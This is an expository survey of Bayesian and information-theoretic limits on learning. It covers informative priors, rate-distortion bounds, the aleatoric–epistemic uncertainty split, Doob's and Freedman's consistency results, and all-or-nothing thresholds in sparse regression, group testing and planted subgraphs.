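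If a prior has K points, the data can carry at most log K of information about the parameter, and they carry that much only if they always show which point is correct. *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) finds that under the prior that maximizes this information, the data carry about ¾ log K when K is large. For n flips of a coin, K therefore grows as n^(2/3). The gaps between points shrink faster than the standard error, which falls as n^(−1/2), so neighboring points eventually become indistinguishable and the prior approaches Jeffreys' smooth prior. The derivation uses approximations from physics and assumes normal noise, but numerical results for the coin agree with it.

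### Scarce data and simpler models

With several parameters, the most informative prior can drop some of them. Mattingly and colleagues consider a radioactive source that contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates k₁ and k₂. A counter measures the source's activity at two times, with normal noise of standard deviation σ. The expected reading at time t is

½ ( e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t) ).

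When the noise σ is large, the best prior allows only two possibilities, that neither isotope decays or that both decay instantly. With less noise, new points appear where k₁ = k₂, which is a simpler model with a single decay rate. A single rate is enough at σ of about 1/7, and points with two different, finite rates become useful only when σ falls to about 1/50. Reducing the noise that much takes roughly 50 times as many repetitions, or perhaps a year of data instead of a week.

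If a prior spreads weight over parameters that the experiment can't measure, the experiment provides less information than it could have. This is a reason to prefer simple models that doesn't depend on the dataset, since we can find the best prior before taking any measurements. The usual reason is that complicated models can fit the noise in a particular dataset.

Parameters that the data barely constrain can distort Jeffreys' prior. Mattingly and colleagues give an example with one parameter whose range is 50 standard errors wide. The other parameters have ranges of at most one standard error, and these shrink to nothing toward one end of the first parameter's range. With ten narrow parameters, Jeffreys' prior for the wide one is proportional to the tenth power of that parameter and puts half its weight in the top 6 percent of the range. Under Jeffreys' prior, including the narrow parameters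 therefore drastically changes the conclusions about the wide one, whereas the most informative prior barely changes when they are included.

A prior on a few points is hard to interpret as a belief, because it almost certainly excludes the true θ. After one head, someone who believed the one-flip prior would be certain that the coin had two heads, and would incur an infinite log loss if it later landed tails. The prior also depends on how much data we plan to collect, so extending the experiment means replacing the prior, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Abbott and Machta reply that Jeffreys' prior has a similar problem, because adding a different kind of experiment changes it too. That is a fair reply to people who use Jeffreys' prior, but not to someone whose prior expresses beliefs. Mattingly and colleagues argue that excluding the true value isn't a flaw, because useful physical theories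 leave out details that an experiment can't detect. Their argument is more convincing as guidance for choosing a model for a planned experiment than for deciding what to believe about θ.

### Bits needed and bits supplied

Mutual information also limits the accuracy of estimates. Let R(D) be the smallest mutual information that a guess can have with θ if its average loss is at most D. Information theorists call R the rate–distortion function, and use it to measure how many bits it takes to store a quantity with an error of D. A guess based on the data can't carry more information about θ than the data do, so any rule with an average loss of D must satisfy

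R(D) ≤ I(θ; X).

Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank (2016), in *Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning*, use this inequality to find lower bounds on the Bayes risk. They calculate the information needed to reach each level of error D and the information the data supply, then solve the inequality for D.

Wu's argument for the normal mean compared these two amounts and gave the exact floor. To prove its formula for the amount needed, let θ have a normal prior with variance τ² and let g be a guess with mean squared error D. The information that g carries is the entropy of θ minus the average entropy that remains once we know g. The remaining entropy is at most that of the error θ − g, and among all distributions with mean square D, the normal has the largest entropy, ½ log(2πeD). The guess must therefore carry at least

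½ log(2πeτ²) − ½ log(2πeD) = ½ log(τ²/D).

If the parameter has a normal prior with variance τ², then n readings with independent normal noise of variance σ² carry ½ log(1 + nτ²/σ²) of information about it. Estimating the parameter with mean squared error D requires at least ½ log(τ²/D), and the two amounts are exactly equal when D is the posterior variance. They match because the posterior mean keeps all the information in the readings and its error is normal with the same variance for every dataset.

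For the crude scale, where τ is 10 kg and σ is 5 kg, one weighing supplies 1.16 bits, just enough to reach the floor of 20. Halving the typical error takes one more bit, for a total of 2.16. Four weighings supply 2.04 bits and five supply 2.20, so five are necessary.

For the uniform coin, the entropy of the prior is zero and the same steps give

D ≥ e^(−2I)/(2πe),

with I in nats. After ten flips the bound is 0.0106, compared with the true floor of 0.0139. In large samples it is about 81 percent of the floor. For absolute error, the distribution with the largest entropy is a two-sided exponential curve, and the bound becomes e^(−I)/(2e). With ten flips this is 0.078, close to the true floor of about 0.09. The small-ball bound was only 0.011 and had the wrong rate, whereas this one falls correctly as 1/√n.

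### Learning to classify

Nokleby and colleagues apply the method to classifiers, which predict a label from a description x, for example a document's topic from its word counts. They measure how accurately a learner can estimate the true probability of each label at each x. These probabilities are a function of x, but in many models the function's values at a few points determine the rest. With two labels and a logistic model, in which the log odds of a label are a weighted sum of d inputs, the probabilities at d suitably chosen points determine all the weights.

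Describing d probabilities to within D takes about d log(1/D) nats, and n labeled examples supply about (d/2) log n. The error therefore can't fall faster than 1/√n, whatever method the learner uses. This argument can also give nearly correct constants. When estimating a die's probabilities, its lower bound on the worst-case total absolute error is only 5 percent below the correct large-sample value.

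Without noise, data can supply information about a parameter twice as fast. Suppose a machine rejects every part longer than an unknown cutoff, and the cutoff and part lengths are all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Watching the machine sort 100 parts provides 6.1 bits about the cutoff, whereas 100 flips of a coin provide 2.7 bits about its bias. With n parts, the information grows as log n rather than ½ log n, so the error in estimating the cutoff can fall as 1/n. Nokleby and colleagues find the same rate in a simple noiseless classification problem.

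### Learning only what matters for prediction

When forecasts are all that matter, a learner may not need to know every detail of θ. Jeon and Van Roy therefore define H_ε as the least information that an approximation to θ must carry if forecasts based on it are to have an average excess log loss of at most ε. If the observations are independent given θ, the best learner's average excess loss over T forecasts, L_T, satisfies

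max over ε of min( H_ε/T, ε ) ≤ L_T ≤ min over ε of ( H_ε/T + ε ).

The upper bound holds because learning the approximation adds at most H_ε to the total excess, and the approximation's error adds at most ε per forecast. The lower bound has two cases. If the data carry less information than H_ε, forecasts based on them still have an excess above ε at the end. The excess on each new forecast never rises as data accumulate, so the average is also above ε. If the data carry at least H_ε, the average excess L_T is at least H_ε/T, because L_T is the mutual information divided by T. At the value of ε where H_ε/T equals ε, the lower bound is ε and the upper bound is 2ε, so the bounds are never more than a factor of two apart.

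In practice, H_ε itself may be hard to calculate, but any convenient approximation to θ gives an upper bound on it. For logistic regression, where each of the d weights has a normal prior with variance 1/d and the inputs are independent standard normal, Jeon and Van Roy add normal noise to the weights. The noisy weights carry at most (d/2) log(1 + 1/(8ε)) nats. Choosing ε = d/(2T) gives

L_T ≤ (d/2T) [ 1 + log(1 + T/(4d)) ].

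With ten weights and 1,000 forecasts, the total excess is at most 21 nats, even though the posterior has no simple formula. The paper gives no matching lower bound for this model, but it does give one for linear regression with the same prior and inputs. With ten weights and a noise variance of 1, that lower bound on the total excess over 1,000 forecasts is 11 nats, and a direct calculation of the information in the data gives an upper bound of 23 nats.

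Yuhong Yang and Barron had proved similar bounds on the worst-case excess in 1999, using Fano's inequality for the lower bound. Their bounds replace H_ε with the logarithm of the number of parameter values needed to approximate every possible θ to within ε. This can be much larger than H_ε because it counts every possibility equally, however improbable. Jeon and Van Roy prefer the Bayesian version because simple priors give good bounds even for complicated models, whereas a worst-case analysis requires a carefully chosen set of possible parameters. But the Bayesian bounds apply only to the average excess over the prior, and the excess can be much larger for a particular θ that the prior makes improbable.

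## Does uncertainty about the parameter also limit prediction?

A forecaster may want to predict the next observation without caring about θ. Not knowing θ still makes forecasts worse, but sometimes only slightly, even when nobody can estimate θ accurately. Even someone who knows θ exactly can make poor forecasts, because the observations are random.

Xu and Raginsky separate these two sources of loss. They treat the next outcome as the unknown quantity and write its Bayes risk as

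best achievable loss with the data = loss of someone who knows θ + minimum excess risk.

The minimum excess risk is the part of the loss that comes only from not knowing θ. It is never negative, because someone who knows θ can simulate a dataset and imitate any forecaster who has only data. It never increases as data accumulate.

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance"), and the second is the smallest possible epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. A forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent has aleatoric uncertainty about rain. If the forecaster's best estimate is 20 percent but lack of data makes that estimate very uncertain, the uncertainty about the estimate is epistemic.

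Suppose θ is an unknown mean with a standard normal prior, and each reading adds normal noise of variance 1. After nine readings, the posterior variance of θ is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1. The next reading is θ plus fresh noise, so the best guess for it is the posterior mean, with an expected squared error of

1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The irreducible part is 1 and the excess is 0.1. After 99 readings the excess is 0.01, but the total cannot fall below 1.

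A small excess therefore doesn't imply accurate forecasts. Xu and Raginsky give an extreme case, in which the outcome is an unknown scale multiplied by noise that averages zero. If a share's daily price change behaves like this, the best guess under squared loss is zero whatever the scale. The excess is then zero even with no data, though the guess may miss by a lot. Under log loss the excess is positive, because a forecaster who knows the scale can state better probabilities.

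### What the parameter still reveals about the next outcome

For log loss, the minimum excess risk equals the information that θ still carries about the next outcome Y, once we have the data:

excess = I(θ; Y | data).

For the Gaussian mean after nine readings, this excess is ½ log 1.1, or 0.048 nats. The excesses add up to the information in the whole dataset and never rise from one forecast to the next, so the next one is at most the average of those before it. Here the first nine total 1.15 nats and average 0.128, so this bound is nearly three times the true value. Clarke and Barron's formula gives a closer approximation. The total grows as (d/2) log n, so the excess on the next forecast shrinks as d/(2n), which is 0.056 here.

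Xu and Raginsky use the same information to bound the excess for other losses. If every outcome is within b of some known value, the excess squared loss is at most 2b² times the information in nats. For any loss between 0 and 1, the excess is at most the square root of half the information. The table applies these results to the eleventh flip of a coin from the uniform machine, given the first ten.

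| Loss | Loss of someone who knows θ | True excess | Bound from the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in nats | 0.500 | 0.0385 | 0.0385 (exact) |
| Squared loss | 0.167 | 0.0139 | 0.0193 |
| 1 for a wrong call, 0 for a right one | 0.250 | 0.0227 | 0.139 |

In smooth models, the best forecaster's excess is therefore at most of order d/n for log loss and for squared loss with bounded outcomes, and at most of order √(d/n) for other bounded losses. It may be far smaller than these bounds. For calling heads or tails, the excess is about 1/(4n), so after 10,000 flips the square-root bound is about 200 times too high. According to *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues, 2021), it is an open problem whether the square root can be dropped for bounded losses in general.

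They also prove a lower bound, which Xu and Raginsky had left open. The information in the formula above can't provide one by itself, because θ may carry information about parts of an observation that don't affect the loss. Suppose each observation consists of two numbers, the first equal to θ₁ and the second equal to θ₂ plus noise, and only errors in predicting the first number count. After one observation, the excess is zero, but θ₂ still carries information about later observations.

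Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues therefore apply the rate–distortion method from the previous section to the excess itself. For smooth models that meet some further conditions, such as linear regression, they find the excess is at least of order d/n. For a normal mean with a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1 and noise variance σ², their large-sample bound is σ²/n, which equals the true excess.

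### Classification without noise

Sometimes θ and a description x determine the label exactly, as with the machine that rejects every part longer than an unknown cutoff. Someone who knows θ then never makes a mistake, so the excess is the learner's error rate. It depends on how varied the possible labeling rules are.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this variety. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. For cutoffs it is 1, because a cutoff can accept or reject any single part, but no cutoff can reject the shorter of two parts and accept the longer. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, it is 3.

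If the VC dimension is d, the number of ways to label n points is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. With d = 3 and 20 points, this allows at most 1,351 labelings, out of more than a million conceivable ones. The labels can't carry more information than the logarithm of that number. An uncertain yes-or-no label has an error rate of at most half its entropy in bits, so the best forecaster's error rate after n examples is at most

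log₂(number of possible labelings) / (2n).

With 100 parts and a cutoff, there are 101 possible labelings, and the bound on the error rate is 3.3 percent. If the cutoff and the lengths are uniformly distributed, the true error rate is 1/(2(n + 2)), or about 0.5 percent. The number of labelings grows roughly as n^d, where d is the VC dimension, so this bound has an extra factor of log n. Xu and Raginsky remove that factor for large samples by again looking at how much each new example adds to the total, which gives an upper bound of order d/n. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire connected the error rate to the VC dimension in 1994, and Xu and Raginsky extend the result to any bounded loss.

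Here the VC dimension describes the rules that could be true, whereas most of learning theory uses it to describe the rules that a learner may choose from. The learner here may use any procedure.

### Easy to predict, impossible to estimate

Suppose a scale adds an unknown constant offset to every weight. Someone weighs a bag n times, and each reading is the bag's weight plus the offset plus noise of variance 1. The weight and the offset have independent normal priors, each with variance 1. The readings depend on the weight and the offset only through their sum, which has a posterior variance of 1/(n + ½).

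| Weighings | Excess squared error in predicting the next reading | Lowest average squared error in estimating the bag's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

A heavier bag with an equally lower offset would produce the same readings, so no number of weighings can separate the bag's weight from the offset. The forecaster can predict readings without separating them, and soon does so almost as well as someone who knows both.

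Neural networks have the same property on a larger scale. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues note that swapping neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Nobody can recover the original arrangement from the outputs, but prediction doesn't depend on it. Xu and Raginsky find that bounds based on error in estimating the function can therefore be much tighter than those based on error in estimating its parameters.

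Prediction is this easy only if the next observation is like the earlier ones. If someone moves the bag to an accurate scale, the excess error in predicting its reading is the full uncertainty about the weight, at least 0.5. Changing the input can also increase the excess error. Suppose y equals θx plus noise of variance 1, θ has a standard normal prior, and all nine observations were at x = 1. The excess error is then x²/10, which is 0.1 at x = 1 but 2.5 at x = 5.

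Futami and Iwata (2023) point out in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* that the bound based on average information ignores how similar the new input is to the old ones. They derive an exact formula by subtracting terms for how much the observations reveal about one another, including how much each earlier observation reveals about the next. In many common models, the terms for the next observation shrink faster than 1/n, so they matter most when data are scarce.

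### Is the split well defined?

Researchers still disagree about how useful the aleatoric–epistemic split is. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Kirchhof and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether the distinction is meaningful, and Sale and colleagues replied in 2026 that the alleged failures are flaws in particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues argue that measures of uncertainty follow from the choice of model and loss, so there is no need to debate them separately. The share-price example supports their claim about the loss, since the excess was zero under squared loss and positive under log loss.

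The split between irreducible and excess variance depends on the model, even if the loss stays the same. Suppose the nine readings of a mean came from two instruments. In one model, all the variation around θ is noise of variance 1. A second model includes which instrument took each reading, with noise variance ½ and an unknown instrument effect of prior variance ½. Before any data, the first reading has variance 2 under both models. This divides into 1 irreducible and 1 excess under the first model, and ½ and 1½ under the second. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same shift when a classifier receives a second feature. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) states that reducibility depends heavily on "what is defined as knowledge".

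Uncertainty can also be epistemic without being reducible. When the bag moves to an accurate scale, the remaining excess of 0.5 is due entirely to ignorance, but more weighings on the first scale will not reduce it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words can't cover all the quantities that researchers use them for. They prefer to define the reducible part as the expected fall in uncertainty after unlimited new data, given a loss, a learning method and a way of collecting data. This definition works for any learning method, but they concede that it usually can't be calculated, and recommend estimating the effect of a finite amount of data instead.

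They also warn against treating a model's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty as the amount that more data will remove. Suppose a coin from the uniform machine lands heads once. The forecast for the next flip is 2/3 heads, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The usual formula counts the mutual information between θ and the next flip, 0.20 bits, as epistemic and the remaining 0.72 bits as aleatoric. Unlimited flips will remove all 0.92 bits if the coin has two heads, but will raise the entropy to 1 bit if it is fair. The 0.20 is correct on average over the coins that could have produced the first head, but can be far off for any one of them. The same is true of every Bayes risk, so the objection is to how people use the number, not to the decomposition.

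Another objection is that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information is not largest under complete ignorance. Before the first flip, it is 0.28 bits for the uniform machine but 1 bit for someone who knows more about the coin, namely that it has either two heads or two tails. Mutual information still makes sense as the expected benefit of learning θ before the next flip, which is all that the minimum excess risk is meant to measure.

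The most serious problem in practice is a wrong model or prior. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, call Xu and Raginsky's assumptions impractical because they require the correct model and an exact posterior. With an approximate posterior, the usual measures give the excess risk the learner would have if that posterior were correct. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses a related failure, in which measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model gets larger even though the training data are still inadequate.

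Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, add a term for this kind of error. They divide a predictor's excess into the spread of the correct posterior and a "deployment gap", the distance between the prediction and the best one available from the same data. Recall the learner who assumed a prior variance of 0.25 when the true variance was 4. After one reading with noise variance 1, that learner's average squared error in predicting the next reading is

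1 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 3.6,

where 1 is noise, 0.8 is the floor for estimating θ, and 1.8 is the deployment gap. The learner, relying on the wrong prior, reports 1 + 0.2.

Calculating the gap requires knowing the correct posterior, so Wizgall and colleagues built 13 datasets where it is known, using real inputs and artificial outcomes. They tested 17 methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Most methods' estimates tracked the spread of the correct posterior more closely than they tracked the predictor's full expected error, because they did not capture the predictor's bias.

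## Does the floor always fall to zero as data accumulate?

For a coin, a normal mean, and most other smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, doubling the data roughly halves the lowest possible average squared error. For a single parameter and large n, the floor is about 1/n times the prior average of 1/I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation. For coins from the uniform machine, 1/I(θ) is θ(1 − θ), which averages 1/6. This gives a floor of about 1/(6n), close to the exact 1/(6(n + 2)).

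In other problems, the floor never reaches zero, falls much more slowly, or barely changes until the data reach a critical amount and then drops almost to zero.

### When different parameters give the same data

When the scale has an unknown offset, the floor never reaches zero, because even unlimited weighings determine only the sum of the bag's weight θ₁ and the offset θ₂. Both have standard normal priors, so the best guess for θ₁ is half the sum, and its error, (θ₁ − θ₂)/2, has variance 1/2. With n weighings, the floor is 1/2 + 1/(4n + 2).

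Only better prior knowledge can lower the limit of 1/2. If the offset had a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the limit would be about 0.01. Two people with different priors for the offset may therefore disagree about the bag's weight forever, even if they see the same readings. With a coin, by contrast, any two people whose priors allow for every bias will eventually agree.

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. The scale model isn't, but putting a known weight on the same scale would reveal the offset and make the model identifiable.

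### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that in an identifiable model, unlimited data determine the parameter for almost every value the prior can produce. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. If θ is drawn from the prior and observations are then drawn independently from the model at θ, the posterior mean of g(θ) converges to g(θ) with probability 1, for any function g with a finite prior average. The posterior probability of any neighborhood of θ also converges to 1.

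The proof has two main steps. First, by the law of large numbers, an infinite sequence of observations reveals how often every kind of outcome occurs. This determines the distribution of the data and, if the model is identifiable, θ itself. Second, the posterior mean is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. By a standard theorem, it converges to the estimate that someone with the whole infinite sequence would make, which is the true value because the sequence determines θ. Most of Miller's work goes into proving the technical point that the rule for recovering θ from the sequence is regular enough to have well-defined probabilities.

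*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states a version of Doob's theorem in which the posterior variance also converges to zero. If the prior variance is finite, the average posterior variance over datasets, which is the floor for squared error, converges to zero too. The theorem does not establish how quickly this happens.

The theorem allows exceptions at some parameter values, as long as the prior gives those values a total probability of zero. They don't affect the floor, because it is an average over the prior. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman, 1963) calls Doob's result "completely satisfactory" when nature draws the parameter from a known distribution. But someone who chose the prior for convenience needs to know which values are exceptions. In the extreme case where a prior puts all its weight on one value, every other value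 is an exception.

Miller replies that this is a poorly chosen prior. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero total volume. Miller concedes that the theorem can't be used to determine whether any particular value is an exception.

### Freedman's counterexamples

When an observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, Freedman shows that the posterior converges to the truth if and only if every neighborhood of the truth has positive prior probability. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is no longer enough.

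Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, writes down the number of flips, and repeats this many times. The coin lands heads a quarter of the time, so the counts average 4. A learner who doesn't know where the counts come from has a prior over all distributions on the positive whole numbers. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a prior that gives every neighborhood of the true distribution positive probability, yet as the counts accumulate, the learner becomes certain that they come from a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time, which would make them average 1.33.

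We can build a simple prior that fails this way. Give half the probability to the false distribution, and divide the rest among distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Q_k agrees with the truth on counts up to k, but beyond that its probabilities shrink very fast, like e^(−2^j) at count j. As k grows, Q_k approaches the truth, so every neighborhood of the truth contains some of these distributions, but we make the prior probability of Q_k proportional to e^(−3^k).

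After 1,000 counts, the largest is typically about 25, which practically rules out every Q_k with k below 24. The rest fit well, and their log-likelihoods exceed the false distribution's by about 2.2 nats per count, or 2,200 nats in total. But their log prior probabilities are lower by more than 10¹⁰ nats. More data make this worse, because larger counts rule out more of the list and the remaining distributions have even lower prior probabilities. The example doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the true distribution has prior probability zero. Someone who ignored the prior and used the observed frequencies would find the true distribution.

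Freedman traces the problem to the tails. Finite data include only finitely many outcomes, so the prior determines what the learner believes about the rest. In the 1960s, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that prevents this failure. For every positive threshold, however small, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions whose KL divergence from the truth is below it. The example violates this condition because every Q_k has infinite divergence from the truth, even though it agrees with the truth on the first k outcomes.

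In a topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a true distribution on the whole numbers lead to inconsistency. Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such priors, so the two looked for failures among priors that practicing Bayesians had proposed. In one example, we measure θ with errors from an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process (a standard prior over distributions) centered on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the posterior mean settles a fixed distance above θ about half the time and the same distance below it otherwise. The sample mean and median both converge to θ.

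Freedman also found priors that work for every distribution on the whole numbers. One such prior generates a distribution by breaking up a stick of length 1. A uniformly random fraction of the stick becomes the probability of outcome 1, a random fraction of the remainder becomes the probability of outcome 2, and so on. A learner with firm opinions about the first few outcomes can keep those opinions and use stick-breaking for the rest.

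Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, argue that such failures are not a realistic worry when the model has finitely many parameters and satisfies Schwartz's condition. In such models, the posterior could fail only if parameter values far from the truth gave densities that oscillated faster and faster around the true density, while their cumulative probabilities came ever closer to the true ones. A modeler would practically have to know the true density already to build in these oscillations. But models with infinitely many parameters, such as mixtures of unlimited numbers of normal curves, can produce them naturally.

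### Unknown functions

When the unknown is a whole function, the floor can fall very slowly. Suppose an outcome depends on d inputs through a function f, and we want to know f at one point from n noisy observations at random points. A function has smoothness β, for β up to 1, if its value changes by at most a constant times r^β over a distance r. For β between 1 and 2, a similar limit with power β − 1 applies to the slope. For β up to 2, Young uses a prior to prove that the worst-case squared error can't fall faster than

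n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

and a local average attains this rate.

When β is at most 1, we can see where the exponent comes from by averaging the observations within a distance h of the point. There are about nh^d of them, so noise contributes a squared error proportional to 1/(nh^d). Within that distance, the function may differ from its value at the point by about h^β, which contributes a squared error of up to about h^(2β). A smaller h reduces the second error but increases the first. The two are equal when h is n^(−1/(2β + d)), and both then have the order given in the formula.

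Halving the squared error takes 2^(1 + d/(2β)) times as much data.

| Number of inputs d | Data needed to halve the error, β = 1 | Data needed to halve the error, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 64 times |

With many input variables, few observations are close to any given point. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides a tenth as long as another's has one ten-billionth of its volume. Greater smoothness helps because it makes more distant observations useful.

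These rates are for the worst function, and the priors used to prove them change with n. But the floor can also fall slowly under a single fixed prior. Suppose f is the path of a particle in Brownian motion over one second, with variance 1 per second, and we take n evenly spaced readings with noise variance 1. The floor for the particle's position halfway through is about 1/(2√n), so halving it takes four times as much data. With 10,000 readings the floor is about 0.005, versus 0.0001 for a particle that stays still. Brownian paths have smoothness just below 1/2, and the formula with β = 1/2 and d = 1 gives the same rate.

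### All or nothing

In other problems, a learner knows almost nothing until the data reach a critical amount, and almost everything soon after. Suppose k of p variables are active, and every set of k variables is equally likely to be the active one. Each observation records the values of all p variables, which are independent standard normal, and an outcome equal to the sum of the active ones plus normal noise of variance σ². Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, show that the lowest possible error changes abruptly at about

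n* = 2k log(p/k) / log(1 + k/σ²)

observations.

The total error is the sum of the squared errors over all variables, with each variable coded as 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't. A learner with no data guesses k/p for every variable, which gives a total error of k(1 − k/p). Even the best learner's error is almost the same as this with slightly fewer than n* observations, but it is close to zero with slightly more. Below n*, no learner can tell whether any of the variables affect the outcome.

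With 10,000 variables, 10 of them active, and noise variance 1, n* is 20 × 6.91/2.40, or about 58. The error with no data is 9.99. If the formula were exact, the error would still be near 9.99 after 50 observations and near zero after 65. But the theorem describes a limit as p grows, so with 10,000 variables the error would fall more gradually.

The formula for n* is the information needed divided by the most that one observation can supply. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 variables from 10,000, so identifying the right set takes 111 bits. The outcome has variance k + σ², of which σ² is noise, so an observation can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + k/σ²), or 1.73 bits. Dividing 111 by 1.73 gives 64 observations, but the formula gives 58 because it approximates the information needed as k log(p/k), or 100 bits, which is accurate only for much larger problems.

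### Why no partial knowledge comes early

This count shows that nobody can identify the whole set with far fewer than n* observations. By itself, it doesn't rule out finding half the active variables with half the data, and earlier bounds had left that possibility open.

Reeves and colleagues point out that partial knowledge would make later observations less informative. If the lowest possible error after m observations is D, the next observation carries at most

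½ log(1 + D/σ²)

nats, because the learner can already predict part of the outcome. A learner who had reduced the error from 10 to 5 would get at most 1.29 bits from the next observation instead of 1.73. But Reeves and colleagues also prove that slightly more than n* observations are enough to identify nearly the whole set, by choosing the set that fits the data best. The data can supply that much information in time only if nearly every observation before n* carries nearly the maximum. The error must therefore stay close to its initial value until then. Their formal proof turns this idea into a bound by showing that, below n*, the KL divergence of the data from pure noise tends to zero.

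The learner gains information from the start, but about whole sets rather than individual variables. After 29 observations, at least about 2 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten remain plausible. Two random sets of ten share a variable only about 1 percent of the time, so nearly all the plausible sets contain none of the active variables. The posterior probability that any particular variable is active has barely changed from 0.001.

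The proof that partial knowledge is impossible below n* requires k < p^(1/2 − δ) for some fixed δ > 0, and a sufficiently large k/σ². Reeves and colleagues left open what happens when k is between √p and p, or when the noise is stronger. If a fixed fraction of the variables is active, the error can still jump, but the learner knows something before the jump and still doesn't know everything after it. *Fundamental limits and algorithms for sparse linear regression with sublinear sparsity* (2021) derives the exact limit of the lowest squared error for a wider range of signals. *The Price of Sparsity* (2025) finds a threshold for observations that each involve only some of the variables, but leaves open whether partial knowledge is impossible below it.

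### Pooled tests and noisy channels

The same jump occurs in pooled medical testing. Suppose 10 of 10,000 people are infected. Each test mixes samples from a random group and is positive if anyone in the group is infected. The groups are large enough that half the tests are positive. Each result then carries at most one bit, and the threshold is 10 log₂(1,000), or about 100 tests. Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, prove that for a class of noiseless problems like this one, a sufficiently strong proof that recovery succeeds just above the threshold also implies that nobody can learn anything useful just below it. This helps because success is usually easier to prove than failure. Their result holds for pooled testing whenever the infected fraction tends to zero.

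The jump depends on choosing all the groups in advance. Someone who chose each group after seeing the previous results could keep halving the list of suspects and find one infected person within 14 tests.

Takeuchi (2026), in *Direct and Converse Theorems in Estimating Signals with Sublinear Sparsity*, studies signals in noisy readings. Suppose k of N readings contain signals of equal height, and k grows slowly enough with N. As N grows, the error vanishes if that height is above √(2 log(N/k)) standard errors, while no estimator does better than the prior if it is below. If the heights vary, the threshold above which the error vanishes is higher than the one below which no estimator beats the prior, and Takeuchi doesn't establish what happens between them.

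For one signal in 1,024 channels, the formula gives 3.7 standard errors. The signal in the earlier channel example was 2.35 standard errors high, yet the best rule found it about 20 percent of the time. Even with a thousand channels, the change is gradual.

### When partial knowledge comes first

Researchers have also studied the recovery of patterns hidden in networks. A known pattern of links joins randomly chosen people, and every other pair is linked at random with probability p. *Sharp thresholds in inference of planted subgraphs* (2023) identifies large families of patterns for which recovery is all or nothing as p changes. If the pattern has enough links per person, recovery is all or nothing exactly when no part of the pattern is denser than the whole.

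*The Fundamental Limits of Recovering Planted Subgraphs* (Lee, Pernice and colleagues, 2025) covers the other dense patterns. The lowest possible error falls in steps as p decreases, with the densest part of the pattern becoming recoverable first. Suppose the pattern consists of two separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, one with 2 log₂ n members and the other with log₂ n. By the paper's formula, when n is large, nothing is recoverable if p is above 1/2, because chance links produce other groups as large as the bigger one. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the bigger group, which contains 80 percent of the hidden links, is recoverable. Below 1/4, both groups are. *Finding Planted Cycles in a Random Graph* (2025) also finds several phases instead of a single jump.

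The kind of noise can matter as much as the pattern of hidden links. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Recovery thresholds for hidden weighted sparse graphs*, study networks in which every pair of nodes has a reading, drawn from one distribution if the pair is a hidden link and from another if it is not. They measure the evidence by the KL divergence between the two distributions. For a wide range of sparse patterns, this divergence must reach a critical value for nearly all the hidden links to be recoverable.

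Suppose the hidden links could be any small set of pairs. The readings are marks, which appear on half the hidden links and, by chance, on an equal number of other pairs. The divergence is then about half the critical value, and choosing all the marked pairs finds half the hidden links. If the readings are instead normal with variance 1, with a higher mean for hidden links, the same divergence isn't enough to find any fixed fraction of the hidden links.

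## What can be learned when every possibility is equally likely?

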